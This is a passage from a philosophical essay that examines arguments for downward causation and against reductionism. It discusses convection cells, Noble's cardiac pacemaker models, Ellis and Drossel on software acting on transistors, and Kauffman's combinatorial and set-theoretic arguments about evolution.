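3. Those relations, including the pushes it receives from its neighbours, explain which way it moves.
4. So nothing remains for the whole cell to explain.

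They accept, correctly, that molecules in a cell act on one another because the molecules belong to the same system. But they reject the idea, easily confused with the first, that the entire cell, including a certain molecule, acts on that molecule.

They accept that a Bénard cell helps to maintain itself, but think it does so indirectly. The cell draws in liquid from its surroundings and sets it circulating, which helps to preserve the conditions for heat to flow. The cell as a whole acts on the liquid only while the liquid is outside it. This account fits a growing cell well, but is less convincing once cells fill the whole dish, because the only liquid left to capture is in other cells. The four-step argument does not depend on this account.

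Juarrero could also point out that the pattern seems to meet both conditions for a constraint. It stays the same while the molecules go round, and without it they would move differently. Mossio and colleagues exclude the pattern by requiring the process to be outside the constraint. There is a good reason for this requirement, although it may seem to settle the question by definition. The pattern *is* the way the molecules move, so it is trivially true that they would move differently without it. Similarly, people in a queue would stand differently if there were no queue, but the queue does not make them line up.

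The heated base and the walls of the dish are boundary conditions, and they are also causes, since turning down the heat makes the convection cells disappear. In a calculation, the pattern of cells is the solution to the equations, given the heat and the walls. It is neither a boundary condition nor an additional cause of each molecule's motion.

### Does an organism act on its own constituents?

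Organisms seem to help Juarrero's case in a way that convection cells don't, because their parts seem to depend on the whole for their existence. The molecules in a convection cell survive when the cell breaks up, but the enzymes and membranes of a bacterium last only as long as the rest of the bacterium keeps replacing them.

Mossio and colleagues reply that "depends on the whole" can mean "depends on the other constraints". An organism's organisation consists of its network of constraints, so the organisation cannot act on that network as something separate from it. They interpret regulation in the same way. When Craver and Bechtel's tennis player starts a match, his heart beats faster because other parts of his body act on it, and the man as a whole exerts no further influence.

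One objection is that enzymes act on molecules that the membrane has already let into the organism. Mossio and colleagues answer that these molecules are not constituents of the organisation, because only constraints are. This is an unusual way to count parts, since most people would call the glucose in someone's muscles part of that person. But the conclusion holds even if glucose counts as a part. An enzyme that changes a glucose molecule is only one component, so the example shows one part of the body acting on another.

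They do accept causation between levels. A blood vessel is much larger and more organised than an oxygen molecule, and it affects where the molecule goes. They call this inter-level causation and reserve "nested causation" for the action of a whole on its own constituents. On their account, closure involves much inter-level causation and no nested causation.

They do not rule out nested causation altogether. It could exist if the same molecule obeyed different laws alone and as part of an organism, but they see no clear case of this in biology. Biologists might also have to speak of nested causation if they could show that no description of the parts and their relations could ever be enough to determine what an organism does, but nobody has shown this. Biologists can still talk *as if* the whole acted on its parts when the full details are unavailable, but this is a convenience that reductionists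 can use too.

### Noble's heart

The physiologist Denis Noble thinks that the heartbeat already provides a clear case of downward causation. The beat starts in the sinoatrial node, a small region of the heart whose cells produce a regular electrical rhythm by themselves. Noble's argument concerns a loop called the Hodgkin cycle:

1. Proteins called ion channels let charged atoms cross the cell's outer membrane.
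2. This flow of charge changes the voltage across the membrane.
3. The voltage affects whether the channels open or close.
4. The change in the channels alters the flow of charge, and the loop continues.

Delays in the loop produce a rhythm. For example, some channels that let potassium out of the cell close slowly after each beat. As this outflow of positive charge fades, the voltage drifts upward until other channels open and set off the next beat.

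A simplified model, with only one type of channel, has two equations:

C dV/dt = −I(V, g)  
dg/dt = α(V)(1 − g) − β(V)g

V is the voltage, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the current flowing out of the cell. The fraction of channels that are open is g. Closed channels open at rate α and open channels close at rate β, and both rates depend on the voltage. Noble regards the voltage as a property of the whole cell, so he concludes that influence runs both upward from channels to cell and downward from cell to channels.

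Noble and Bourret illustrate this with a simulation based on a 1984 model of the sinoatrial node. The Physiome Project's *Noble, Noble, 1984* provides a version of the model that reproduces the original results. When the voltage was free to vary, it rose and fell regularly, as did the activity of the channels. Holding the voltage constant stopped the channels' rhythm. This is because α and β in the second equation are constant when V is fixed, so g moves steadily towards α/(α + β) and stays there.

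Experiments on real heart cells partly confirm this. Physiologists can use an electronic circuit called a voltage clamp to hold the voltage across a membrane fixed. According to *Cellular and Subcellular Mechanisms of Cardiac Pacemaker Oscillations*, this can interrupt the membrane's rhythm at any time. But heart cells can also have a second rhythm, in which an internal store repeatedly releases calcium and takes it up again. This rhythm continues under the clamp, and researchers recorded the resulting oscillations in current and force. Cells without a working outer membrane still contracted rhythmically when the researchers raised the calcium level.

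*Cytosolic calcium ions exert a major influence on the firing rate* reports that rhythmic calcium signals in sinoatrial cells can last for several seconds after a voltage clamp is applied. Yaniv, Lakatta and Maltsev (2015), in *From two competing oscillators to one coupled-clock pacemaker cell system*, argue that the membrane and the calcium store adjust to each other on every beat and that neither dominates. In one experiment, a substance that binds calcium lengthened the time between beats in rabbit cells. A flash of light made it release the calcium, which restored the calcium signals within the same beat.

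These results make one of Noble's earlier claims hard to maintain. In *Biophysics and systems biology*, Noble (2010) wrote that no oscillator exists at the level of protein networks inside the cell, and that the rhythm arises only at the level of the whole cell. In his first model, from the early 1960s, the rhythm would have stopped if a drug had blocked any one of the channels. He now emphasises that the heart has several ways to keep time, and *The cardiac pacemakers* (Noble, 2025) describes at least three networks that can take over from one another.

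The clamp still supports Woodward's view that a membrane's voltage affects its channels. But the voltage and the channels are again separate components, so the loop does not show that the whole cell acts on its own parts.

Noble and Bourret stress that the cell and its channels interact simultaneously, not in successive steps like those of a chemical cycle. But each affects only the other's *later* state, as in Alwyn Scott's equations for a growing eddy, so Kim's circularity problem does not arise.

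### Is there a privileged level of causation?

Noble draws a general conclusion he calls biological relativity, which his *A theory of biological relativity* defines as the principle that there is, a priori, no privileged level of causation. Noble, Tasaki and colleagues (2019), in *Biological Relativity Requires Circular Causality but Not Symmetry of Causation*, explain that "a priori" means before anyone has done the relevant experiments. They identify upward causation with the processes that the lower-level equations describe, and downward causation with the constraints that higher levels impose by setting many of the initial and boundary conditions for those equations.

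The voltage fits this definition awkwardly, because it is a variable that the equations calculate and becomes a fixed condition only when someone clamps it. Athletic training is a better example. Athletes have slow resting heart rates, and Noble and colleagues cite evidence that training changes how their heart cells regulate a certain gene, which can reduce one of the currents that drive the rhythm by as much as half. The decision to train has therefore changed a number in the equations for the athlete's heart cells. As Noble and colleagues put it, this changes the solution to the equations without altering the laws of molecular behaviour. Kim would allow that the whole person has affected their own cells in this way, because the effect takes place over months.

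Noble and Bourret go further and call biological relativity a mathematical necessity. They are right that differential equations alone do not determine what happens. For example, suppose a quantity x decays at a rate proportional to its size:

dx/dt = −kx, so x(t) = x₀e⁻ᵏᵗ

Nobody can calculate x at a later time without knowing its starting value, x₀. But x₀ need not be a higher-level fact, since the starting positions of the particles in a gas are also initial conditions. Noble and colleagues say that some conditions come from random molecular motion and not from any higher level. The mathematics therefore shows that *laws* alone are not enough to calculate x. Reductive physicalists agree, because their complete description of the world includes the positions of all the particles as well as the laws they obey.

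What counts as a boundary condition also depends on the model. Noble and colleagues recall that heart models began to calculate changes in ion concentrations in the 1980s. Once potassium could vary, the modellers also had to include the pumps that move it, then sodium, then calcium and the stores that release it. Noble compares this to tumbling a row of dominoes. Each addition turned a boundary condition into a variable. A reductionist can imagine continuing until the model includes everything, leaving no higher level outside it to set the conditions.

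No physiologist could build that model, so Noble's principle is still good advice about research. It is also a strong reply to his usual opponents, who think that the genome determines the organism. Noble and colleagues describe identical twins who developed very different bodies after one took up running and the other weightlifting. This refutes the idea that genes alone fix the body, but it is consistent with physicalism, since the twins' bodies and surroundings differed physically in many ways despite their shared genes.

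*Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* uses Aristotle's vocabulary for a similar idea. It treats the heart, petrol engines and electronic clocks as oscillators whose rhythm comes from the shape of their structures, and calls this formal causation. The structure matters, but in all three examples it works through parts that push, pull or charge one another.

### Does software move electrons?

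Computers are an attractive test because engineers designed them and know how they work at every level. George Ellis and Barbara Drossel (2019), in *How Downwards Causation Occurs in Digital Computers*, argue that algorithms are abstract, yet control whether electrons flow through particular transistors at particular times. A transistor is a tiny switch in which a voltage at one terminal determines whether current can pass between the other two. In outline, a program runs like this:

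1. The computer stores the program as a physical pattern, for example of electric charges in its memory.
2. Circuits read an instruction from this pattern and apply voltages to certain transistors.
3. The voltages determine which transistors let current through.
4. The currents set the voltages for the next step.

*Recognising Top-Down Causation* (2012) makes the point with everyday software: the electrons follow different routes depending on whether someone has loaded a music player or a word processor. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) puts the argument in terms of the Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's total energy from which physicists work out how it will change. For the electrons in a transistor, one can write it schematically as:

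H(t) = H₀ + H_V(t)

H₀ describes the electrons and ions of the material and is the same whatever program is running. H_V(t) describes the effect of the applied voltages, which change as the program runs. The paper argues that this is causation because "a different algorithm results in different electron flows". It also calls the case strong emergence, on the grounds that nobody could deduce the program's logic from H₀. *Quantum physics, digital computers, and life from a holistic perspective* (2024) describes such a potential as downward causation through constraints.

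The claim about different algorithms is correct and would satisfy most difference-making theories, but strong emergence does not follow from it. A reductionist can reply that the stored program is a physical arrangement, so a complete physical description of the computer already includes it. Given that description, the signals from the keyboard and network, and the laws of physics, a physicist with unlimited computing power could predict the currents, or their odds, without knowing what the program was for. H₀ is not a complete description because it covers only the material of a transistor. The voltages in H_V(t) come from charges elsewhere in the computer and its power supply. If the physicist includes those charges in the system, the outside influence becomes an interaction among the system's parts. Mossio and colleagues reason the same way about Sperry's wheel.

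Ellis and Drossel could answer that the algorithm is not identical with any one pattern of charges. Two computers with different chips can run the same algorithm, which explains why both produce the same sorted list even though their electrons take different routes. This is again multiple realizability, a good reason to mention the algorithm in an explanation. But an algorithm moves no electrons unless it is stored in a machine. Erasing the memory stops the program, although the algorithm still exists as a piece of mathematics. A physical copy of the algorithm is what acts on the transistors. A non-reductive physicalist can hold that this copy has its effects by virtue of the algorithm it embodies, without supposing that physics leaves the currents undetermined.

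The stored program meets both conditions for a constraint, because the code usually stays the same while it runs and makes a large difference to the currents. The program is also a cause, but it acts as one component of the computer on others, and the computer as a whole does not act on its transistors. Physicists represent this cause as H_V(t) when they leave the memory and the other circuits out of the calculation.

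## What does Kauffman's argument from combinatorial explosion show?

Kauffman's cycle of work and constraint explains how a cell keeps itself going, but not why the universe contains cells, or hearts, in the first place. His answer to that question begins with numbers. Simple building blocks can combine in so many ways that the universe will never try most of the combinations, and he concludes that physics alone cannot explain which complex things exist. The argument runs roughly as follows:

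1. The universe has made all the stable kinds of atom.
2. It has made only a tiny fraction of the possible complex things, such as proteins and organisms.
3. So, above the level of atoms, it never visits most of its possible states.
4. Which complex things exist therefore depends on history and, in living things, on function. Hearts exist because they pump blood, and animals whose hearts pumped well left more offspring.
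5. So nobody can fully explain what exists by starting from the laws of physics and working upward.

A system is ergodic if, over a long enough time, it spends equal time in equal regions of its space of possible states. Step 3 is the claim that the universe is non-ergodic for complex things. Step 1 is reasonable. Kauffman and Roli (2024) count 98 stable atoms, which is too high because only about 80 elements have a stable form, but the universe has made all of those.

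### Counting proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and cells build their proteins from 20 kinds. A chain of 200 amino acids has 20 options at each place, so there are 20²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10²⁶⁰, possible chains. A length of 200 is modest, since Kauffman gives about 350 as typical.

In *The Open Universe* (2009), Kauffman imagines that the 10⁸⁰ particles in the known universe do nothing but make proteins of this length, working at the Planck time scale. The Planck time, about 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, is the shortest interval that physicists usually treat as meaningful. He says making every possible such protein once would take 10³⁹ lifetimes of the universe.

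This figure doesn't follow if each particle makes one protein per Planck time. The universe is about 4.35 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, or 8 × 10⁶⁰ Planck times. With 10⁸⁰ particles, that gives 8 × 10¹⁴⁰ proteins so far, so making the whole set would take 2 × 10¹¹⁹ lifetimes of the universe. Kauffman's smaller number comes from an earlier calculation in *The Nonergodic Universe*, a chapter of his book *Investigations* (2000), where he counted *pairs* of particles, since a reaction needs two things to collide. There are about 10¹⁶⁰ pairs. He also tried slower rates, including one per femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), the time a fast chemical reaction takes, and one per microsecond, in the short essay *What Do You Believe Is True Even Though You Cannot Prove It?* (2005).

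| What makes one protein at a time | How often | Proteins made so far | Lifetimes needed for all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pair of particles | Every Planck time | 8 × 10²²⁰ | 2 × 10³⁹ |
| Each pair of particles | Every femtosecond | 4 × 10¹⁹² | 4 × 10⁶⁷ |
| Each particle | Every Planck time | 8 × 10¹⁴⁰ | 2 × 10¹¹⁹ |
| Each particle | Every microsecond | 4 × 10¹⁰³ | 4 × 10¹⁵⁶ |

*Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (Kauffman, 2022) instead gives the answer as the age of the universe "raised to the 37th power". Taken literally, that would be more than 10⁶⁰⁰ seconds, so Kauffman presumably means 10³⁷ times the age of the universe.

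The discrepancies don't matter much, because every version of the calculation greatly underestimates the time required. Each version ignores the distances between particles, assumes that no protein is ever made twice, and allows one or two particles to produce a molecule that contains thousands of atoms. Step 3 is therefore secure as a claim about sequences of amino acids.

"Above the level of atoms" is too low a boundary, though. At the fastest rate in the table, the universe would already have had time to make every chain of up to 169 amino acids. Kauffman puts the boundary at around 500 daltons, the mass of a chain of four or five amino acids. He also cites a suggestion by the chemist Manfred Eigen that life on Earth has produced perhaps 10⁶⁰ proteins, which would be about enough to include every chain of 46 amino acids.

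### Do laws lose their grip when most states go unvisited?

A counter with a 260-digit display that started at zero at the Big Bang and added one every Planck time would now show a 61-digit number. It would have missed almost all of the 10²⁶⁰ numbers it can display, yet a simple rule would determine every number it had shown. A law can therefore determine exactly which states a system visits even when the system leaves nearly all its possible states unvisited, so step 5 does not follow from step 3.

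The same point applies to real matter, such as a box of gas. A litre of air holds about 2.5 × 10²² molecules. If you record only which half of the box each molecule is in, there are already 2 to the power of 2.5 × 10²² possible arrangements, a number with more than 10²¹ digits. If the air had switched to a new arrangement every Planck time since the Big Bang, it would have gone through about 10⁶¹ of them. By this measure, the air is much further from visiting all its states than the universe is from making all proteins of 200 amino acids, yet nobody thinks that air is exempt from the laws of physics. Kauffman acknowledges in *The Nonergodic Universe* that a gas reaches equilibrium without sampling all its exact arrangements.

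The air still differs from proteins in that nearly all its arrangements have the same temperature and pressure, so it doesn't matter which ones it misses. With proteins it can matter a great deal, because changing a single amino acid can disable an enzyme. You therefore need to know the history of proteins to know which ones exist, but you can know the pressure of the air without its history.

In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, Longo, Montévil and Kauffman (2012) conclude that a lack of ergodicity is not enough to support their stronger claim about evolution, that its space of possibilities itself changes. They give the example of glass. As glass cools, its molecules get stuck in one of a huge variety of arrangements, depending on how it cooled. Glass is non-ergodic and has a history, but its possible states are much alike, and physicists can describe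 them all within one fixed space of possibilities. Longo and colleagues add that the protein calculation would be consistent with the universe visiting every possibility given infinite time.

Kauffman has since drawn a much bolder conclusion, that the second law of thermodynamics is not universal. The law says that the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, tends to increase. In his 2022 paper, Kauffman compares Eigen's 10⁶⁰ proteins with the 10²⁶⁰⁰ possible ones that are 2,000 amino acids long. He argues that entropy has decreased because life occupies a small and shrinking share of what is possible. But a larger number of possible proteins does not lower the entropy of the matter that exists. *Biocosmology* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022), which he co-wrote the same year, takes the opposite view that the second law applies to life without exception once you count the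 Sun, which supplies the energy that living things use to stay organised.

### The adjacent possible

Kauffman's idea that possibilities multiply goes beyond the protein calculation. He originally defined the adjacent possible as the set of all kinds of organic molecule that don't yet exist on or near the Earth but that a single reaction among the existing ones could produce. Once some of these form, they can take part in further reactions, which makes new kinds of molecule possible. Kauffman estimated in 2005 that the Earth had a few hundred kinds of organic molecule before life and now has perhaps a trillion or more.

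Kauffman extends the idea to species, tools and institutions. For example, a swim bladder was one step away once lungfish existed, but not before multicellular animals did.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a mathematical model of this growth. Marina Cortês and Andrew Liddle are cosmologists, Lee Smolin is a theoretical physicist, and TAP stands for the theory of the adjacent possible. The equation is:

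Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ(1 − μ) + Σ αᵢ C(Mₜ, i), summed from i = 2 to i = Mₜ

- Mₜ is the number of different things that exist at step t.
- μ is the fraction of existing things that disappear at each step, through extinction or by going out of use.
- i is how many existing things go into a combination.
- C(Mₜ, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from Mₜ. For example, you can choose two things from three in three ways.
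- αᵢ is the fraction of combinations of i things that actually produce something new. It usually falls as i rises, because it is harder to combine many things than a few.

Suppose that nothing disappears and every combination works. Two things make one pair, for a total of three things. Those three make three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. Those seven make 120 combinations, for a total of 127. The next total is about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the one after that has more than 10³⁷ digits.

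The growth starts slowly because few combinations work in practice. The next table assumes that one in a hundred combinations works, whatever its size.

| Things that exist | Combinations of two or more | New things per step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 26 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 1,013 | About 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,555 | About 10,500 |

If we start with two things, the total barely grows for dozens of steps, but it passes ten billion after 85. Growth speeds up because each new thing at least doubles the number of combinations, since it can replace a member of any existing combination. The wait for the next new thing therefore falls by at least half each time. If the first wait is 1, the total wait is at most 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which never exceeds 2, however many things appear.

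With discrete steps the total always stays finite, but a version in continuous time reaches infinity at a definite moment, as *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows. If M grows at the rate k2ᴹ, where k is a constant, and starts from M₀ at time t₀, then this moment is:

t* = t₀ + 1/(k · 2ᴹ⁰ · ln 2)

The explosion is hard to prevent. If only one combination in ten thousand works, it comes after about 7,800 steps instead of 85. Extinction either eliminates everything or delays the explosion. In the example with one success in a hundred, the threshold is a loss of 0.5 per cent per step. At 1 per cent everything eventually disappears, but at 0.499 per cent the explosion still comes, after 504 steps.

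### What the equation has been fitted to

According to *Reaction Diffusion TAP* (2023), the model was originally meant to explain the industrial revolution, when the variety of goods rose sharply after some 100,000 years of slow innovation. Cortês and colleagues report that economists and others have since used it to study income per head, the diversity of manufactured goods and the family tree of US patents. Kauffman says it also roughly fits the growth in the number of kinds of molecule over 13.8 billion years, species over 4 billion years and human technologies over 2.6 million years.

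These fits are weak evidence for the mechanism. Many processes produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise, and Cortês and colleagues describe the model as a family of equations that one can partly tune to the circumstances. The model also treats any combination as a candidate, although, as they point out, dogs do not evolve by merging their genomes with those of coffee beans. The basic equation also regenerates the same combinations at every step. In the example where every combination works, correcting this changes the sequence from 2, 3, 7, 127 to 2, 3, 6, 59, but the growth is still explosive. Kauffman admits that the model leaves out interactions between the things it counts, such as one species creating a niche for another, and he and Roli call it a "crude model" of chemical diversity.

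Even a perfect fit would not count against reductionism. The starting number and the constants determine every later total in the equation, so an explosion of possibilities can itself be governed by a law. The equation gives only how many new things appear, not which ones, but that is a limit of the model.

A harder question is whether evolution creates new possibilities or only reaches existing ones. *Biocosmology* draws a comparison with the early universe, where atomic nuclei could not hold together until the universe had cooled enough, about three minutes after the Big Bang. Cortês and colleagues insist that nuclei did not enlarge the space of possible states, because their states had always been part of it but were unoccupied. A second paper by Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), also called *Biocosmology*, concedes that a reductionist can describe proteins in the same way. A reductionist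 will speak of newly occupied states and an emergentist of newly emergent ones, but both will do the same calculations.

In *Stuart Kauffman's Metaphysics of the Adjacent Possible*, the philosopher Van der Merwe asks what determines which things belong to the adjacent possible. Kauffman would presumably exclude cannibal zombies, so it can't contain just anything. If the laws of nature determine what belongs, then life is still bound by them, and if nothing does, the idea explains very little. For molecules, Kauffman's own definition suggests an answer that suits a reductionist well, because the laws of chemistry determine what one reaction can produce.

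### Elsasser's immense numbers and Davies's computer

Two other scientists have argued from enormous numbers to limits on physics. Walter Elsasser, a physicist who turned to theoretical biology in the 1950s, called numbers beyond roughly 10¹⁰⁰ "immense" because they exceed anything countable in the physical universe. The molecules in a cell have an immense number of possible arrangements, so no two cells are likely to be exactly alike. Biologists therefore cannot test a law on a sample of identical cells, as physicists can with electrons. Elsasser thought this left room for biological regularities that nobody could deduce from physics, even though every cell obeys physical laws.

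Elsasser was right that biologists have to work with classes whose members differ. But a law can govern a case that happens only once. Every boulder has a unique shape, yet an engineer can calculate how it will roll. The litre of air also has an immense number of possible arrangements and will probably never repeat one exactly. Elsasser's argument identifies a limit on what biologists can test by repetition, but it does not show that physics leaves a cell's behaviour undetermined.

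The physicist Paul Davies tried to close that gap in 2004 by treating the universe as a computer. As Kauffman reports in his 2022 paper, Davies holds that a physical law can operate only within the resources of the universe, whose matter can have processed at most about 10¹²⁰ bits of information since the Big Bang. If predicting a system would take more than that, the microscopic laws do not fully determine its behaviour, and an emergent law could operate without conflicting with them. Davies places the threshold at proteins of about 60 to 90 amino acids and at nucleic acids, such as DNA, of about 200 units. A chain of 90 amino acids has 20⁹⁰, or about 10¹¹⁷, possible sequences, and a nucleic acid of 200 units has 4²⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, both close to the limit.

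Unlike Elsasser's argument, this one would limit the laws themselves if it worked. But it assumes that nature has to compute what happens next, which few physicists accept. On the usual view, a planet follows its orbit whether or not anything could calculate that orbit. Specifying one protein also takes far fewer bits than there are possible proteins. A sequence of 90 amino acids takes about 390 bits. Davies's case is stronger for quantum states, because a full description of many interacting particles may need a separate number for every possible arrangement.

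Even then, it follows only that emergent laws would be permitted. Kauffman goes further and treats the vast number of possible biospheres as positive evidence for emergence. But the size of such numbers depends on what one counts. In one calculation, Cortês and colleagues count every possible set of single-celled species, then note that a typical set would need more matter than the observable universe contains.

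### What history and selection explain

The protein calculation does raise a good question about why these proteins exist and not others. *Biocosmology* estimates that living things contain about a billion different proteins at any one time, out of 20¹⁰⁰⁰ possible proteins with 1,000 amino acids. The missing proteins have almost the same physical properties as the existing ones, and the laws of chemistry allow both. Cortês and colleagues therefore propose that a protein exists both because the laws of physics allow cells to make it and because it does something that helps an organism survive.

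They call the second part downward causation, and say that "the heart exists because the cat exists". This could mean that a particular cat's heart keeps beating because the rest of the cat supplies it with oxygen and food, which is one part of an animal acting on another. Or it could mean that cats have hearts because of natural selection among their ancestors, which, as with Campbell's termite jaws, is an effect of earlier organisms on later ones.

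A reductionist can also reply that if the laws and the complete state of the Earth four billion years ago fixed what followed, or its odds, that includes which proteins exist today. Cortês and colleagues answer that a tiny change in that state would have produced different proteins under the same laws, so the laws and the starting state do not give a satisfying reason for the outcome. This is a strong point about explanation. By Yablo's standard, an exact history of every particle is too specific to be the best explanation of hearts, because animals would probably have evolved them even if the available proteins had been slightly different.

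The same consideration weakens the claim that life is on a unique path. Kauffman has estimated that about 10⁸ different enzymes might be enough to carry out every catalytic task, because many sequences can do the same task. Life can never try every sequence, but it might be able to try most of the catalytic tasks. Cortês and colleagues argue that evolution would produce completely different creatures if it ran again, and cite the new families of species that spread after each of five mass extinctions. But Longo and colleagues cite the similar eyes that octopuses and vertebrates evolved separately. Accidents of history probably explain much of a protein's exact sequence, while selection explains why something that does its job exists.

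Cortês and colleagues accept that functional explanations are compatible with physicalism and that every step in a protein's history obeys the laws of microphysics. Longo and colleagues allow that physics could ultimately explain how an existing heart behaves. Kauffman's case against reductionism therefore has to depend on his claim, repeated in *Emergence Is Not Engineering*, that nobody could list in advance the functions evolution will discover.

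## If evolution cannot be predicted, is reductionism false?

Kauffman bases this claim on organs that have changed their function, such as lungs that became swim bladders and jawbones that became part of the ear. He thinks nobody could have listed the new functions before they appeared, and concludes that no law of nature entails the course of evolution. Longo and colleagues made this argument in 2012, and Kauffman has since extended it with the computer scientist Andrea Roli.

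### From unlistable functions to a missing law

Kauffman contrasts evolution with what he calls the Newtonian paradigm, the way physicists have explained motion since Newton. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (Kauffman, 2013), his example is seven balls rolling on a billiard table:

1. Choose the variables, here the position and momentum of each ball.
2. State the phase space, which contains every combination of values the variables could have. The edges of the table limit it.
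3. Write the laws of motion as equations.
4. Put in the starting positions and momenta, and solve the equations.

The solution follows from the laws, the starting conditions and the edges of the table as a conclusion follows from its premises. Kauffman means this when he writes that a law *entails* what happens. Entailment does not guarantee useful predictions. Three bodies that attract one another by gravity can move chaotically, so a tiny error in measuring their starting positions ruins a long-range forecast. Kauffman accepts that laws still entail their motion, so his claim about evolution is stronger than the claim that evolution is unpredictable.

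His main example is the swim bladder, a sac of gas that lets a fish hover at one depth. According to Longo and colleagues, it began when water got into the lungs of some lungfish, leaving a sac of air and water that happened to help with buoyancy. When a feature that evolved for one reason turns out to be useful for another, biologists call the change a preadaptation or exaptation. Feathers, for instance, probably kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

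Could anyone name every preadaptation that might arise in humans over the next three million years? Longo and colleagues think not. Nobody can list all the environments in which future humans might live, or say which of their features would turn out to be useful there. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Natural selection preserves parts of organisms because of what they do, so functions are among the variables that matter in evolution.
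2. Nobody can list the possible functions in advance.
3. So nobody can state the phase space of evolution in advance.
4. Without a phase space, nobody can write equations of motion for evolution.
5. So no law entails evolution.

They add that nobody could solve the equations anyway, because the solution would depend on each organism's niche, the set of conditions in which it can live. We can tell which features of the surroundings belong to the niche only after the organism has survived there.

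### What Kauffman accepts

Longo and colleagues accept that physics could explain how an existing heart works, but deny that it could explain why there are hearts. A heart pumps blood, makes sounds and jiggles the fluid around it, but only the pumping helps to keep the animal alive and so explains why its descendants have hearts too. Kauffman therefore defines a part's function as whichever of its effects help to sustain the whole.

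A function in this sense does not require a mind. Kauffman and Roli's chapter in *Evolution "On Purpose"* (2023) describes a set of nine peptides, or short chains of amino acids, that chemists have made in the laboratory. The first peptide joins two fragments to make another copy of the second, the second does the same for the third, and so on until the ninth makes another copy of the first. Each peptide also jiggles the water in the dish, but its function is to join the fragments, because that sustains the set.

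A reductionist can accept this definition, since it mentions only effects and survival. The concession about existing hearts is a bigger problem for Kauffman. The history of hearts consists of animals living, breeding and dying. If physics can account for what all existing animals and their surroundings do in the next second, it can account for the second after that, and so on through all of evolution, or at least give the probability of each outcome. Kauffman could answer that physics explains a heart only within given surroundings, and that evolution keeps changing those surroundings. But a complete physical description would include the surroundings, since they are physical too.

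### Does a niche cause anything?

Once fish had swim bladders, other organisms could evolve to live inside them, as the worm *Anguillicola crassus* does in eels. Swim bladders spread because they helped fish to float, and their suitability as a home for worms played no part. Longo and colleagues conclude that evolution creates new opportunities without selection acting to produce them.

They call the relation between a niche and its occupant *enablement*. An empty swim bladder makes it possible for a worm to live there, but it does nothing to make one appear, unlike the edge of a billiard table, which pushes back on a ball. They reserve the word "cause" for whatever changes the normal course of events, such as a mutation or the bacterium that gives pneumonia to someone whose weak lungs may have enabled the infection.

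Kauffman gives an economic example in *Towards a Post Reductionist Science: The Open Universe*. By the early 1980s, North American homes had many television sets and many channels, so someone could make money by selling a remote control. That opportunity helps explain why people invented and sold one, although it did not make anyone do so. In biology, Kauffman calls such an opportunity a "blind final cause". It helps explain why an adaptation spreads, even though nobody intended it to.

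The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't reveal an influence outside ordinary causation. Oxygen takes part in a fire as much as the wood does, even though people say that the match causes the fire and oxygen merely enables it. By Woodward's test, swim bladders are a cause of the worm's way of life, because removing them would change it. The worm also feeds on blood from the bladder's wall, which is an ordinary physical process.

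Kauffman extends the idea to quantum mechanics. Physicists often represent a particle's surroundings by a term called the potential, and he holds that this term enables the particle's behaviour but plays no causal role. In a transistor, though, the potential represents voltages, which Ellis and Drossel rightly count as a cause.

### The argument from set theory

Kauffman and Roli go further and argue that no mathematics based on set theory can deduce what will evolve. They ask how many uses a screwdriver had in London on 22 March 2021. Someone could turn a screw with it, open a tin of paint, wedge a door shut, or tie it to a stick to spear fish and then rent the spear to local fishermen for 5 per cent of the catch. Their reasoning has five steps:

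1. The number of uses is indefinite.
2. The uses have no natural order, as whole numbers do, and one use does not imply another. For example, you cannot deduce that an engine block will crack coconuts from the fact that it makes a good paperweight.
3. So no procedure can list all the uses.
4. By the axiom of extensionality, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Nobody can prove that the uses of a screwdriver are the same as the uses of an engine block, so the axiom does not apply to uses.
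5. Without that axiom there is no set theory of uses, and so no numbers or equations for new functions either.

Step 4 confuses what makes two sets identical with what anyone can prove about them. For more than 350 years, nobody could prove that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers for any whole number n greater than 2. So nobody could prove that the set of such n for which the equation has a solution is identical with the empty set. The two sets were identical all along, so the lack of a proof was not a failure of extensionality.

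A set also does not need a complete list of its members. Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that no list can contain every real number, and set theory grew out of results like this one. The axioms of set theory do not require a natural order either.

Kauffman and Roli could make a better argument from vagueness. Wedging a door shut and propping a window open might count as one use or two, and if there is no fact about what counts as a single use, there may be no definite set of uses. But "mountain" is also vague, so Scotland has no exact number of mountains, yet the rock in them still erodes according to physical laws. The vagueness of a category limits what one can say using it, but does not exempt the things in it from those laws.

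Their own work also shows how mathematics can avoid the problem. In the same chapter, they apply the equation for growing possibilities to molecules, species and tools by treating them all as "things" with no particular properties, so they don't need a list of what the tools are for. Physicists do something similar when they describe a lung by the positions of its atoms.

### Physics does not need a list of functions

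The most serious objection to Kauffman is that nobody has to list functions in order to state a physical phase space. Jeremy Butterfield, a philosopher of physics, makes a relevant point in a statement for the Seven Pines Symposium (2007). He counts it among the triumphs of reductionism that physicists have uniform rules for building the state space of a composite system from the state spaces of its parts. For N particles in classical mechanics, a state is:

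(x₁, p₁, x₂, p₂, …, x_N, p_N)

Each x stands for three position coordinates and each p for three momentum components, so the state consists of 6N numbers. Quantum mechanics has a different but equally general rule. Butterfield adds that physicists have found no forces that appear only when the number of particles passes some threshold.

A fish with lungs and a fish with a swim bladder correspond to different regions of this space. Before there were fish, nobody could have known that one of those regions would be good for floating, but the laws apply to the particles whether or not anyone knows this. Kauffman's protein calculation relies on the same kind of description, because it counts possible chains of amino acids without specifying what any of them could do.

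Longo and colleagues consider whether phase spaces also change in physics, since the number of particles in a system can vary. They accept that physicists can handle this, because every new electron has the same known properties as the others. They think biological functions are different. A new function may begin with a quantum event, but it "does not belong to the quantum phase space", because selection acts on it in a population of organisms.

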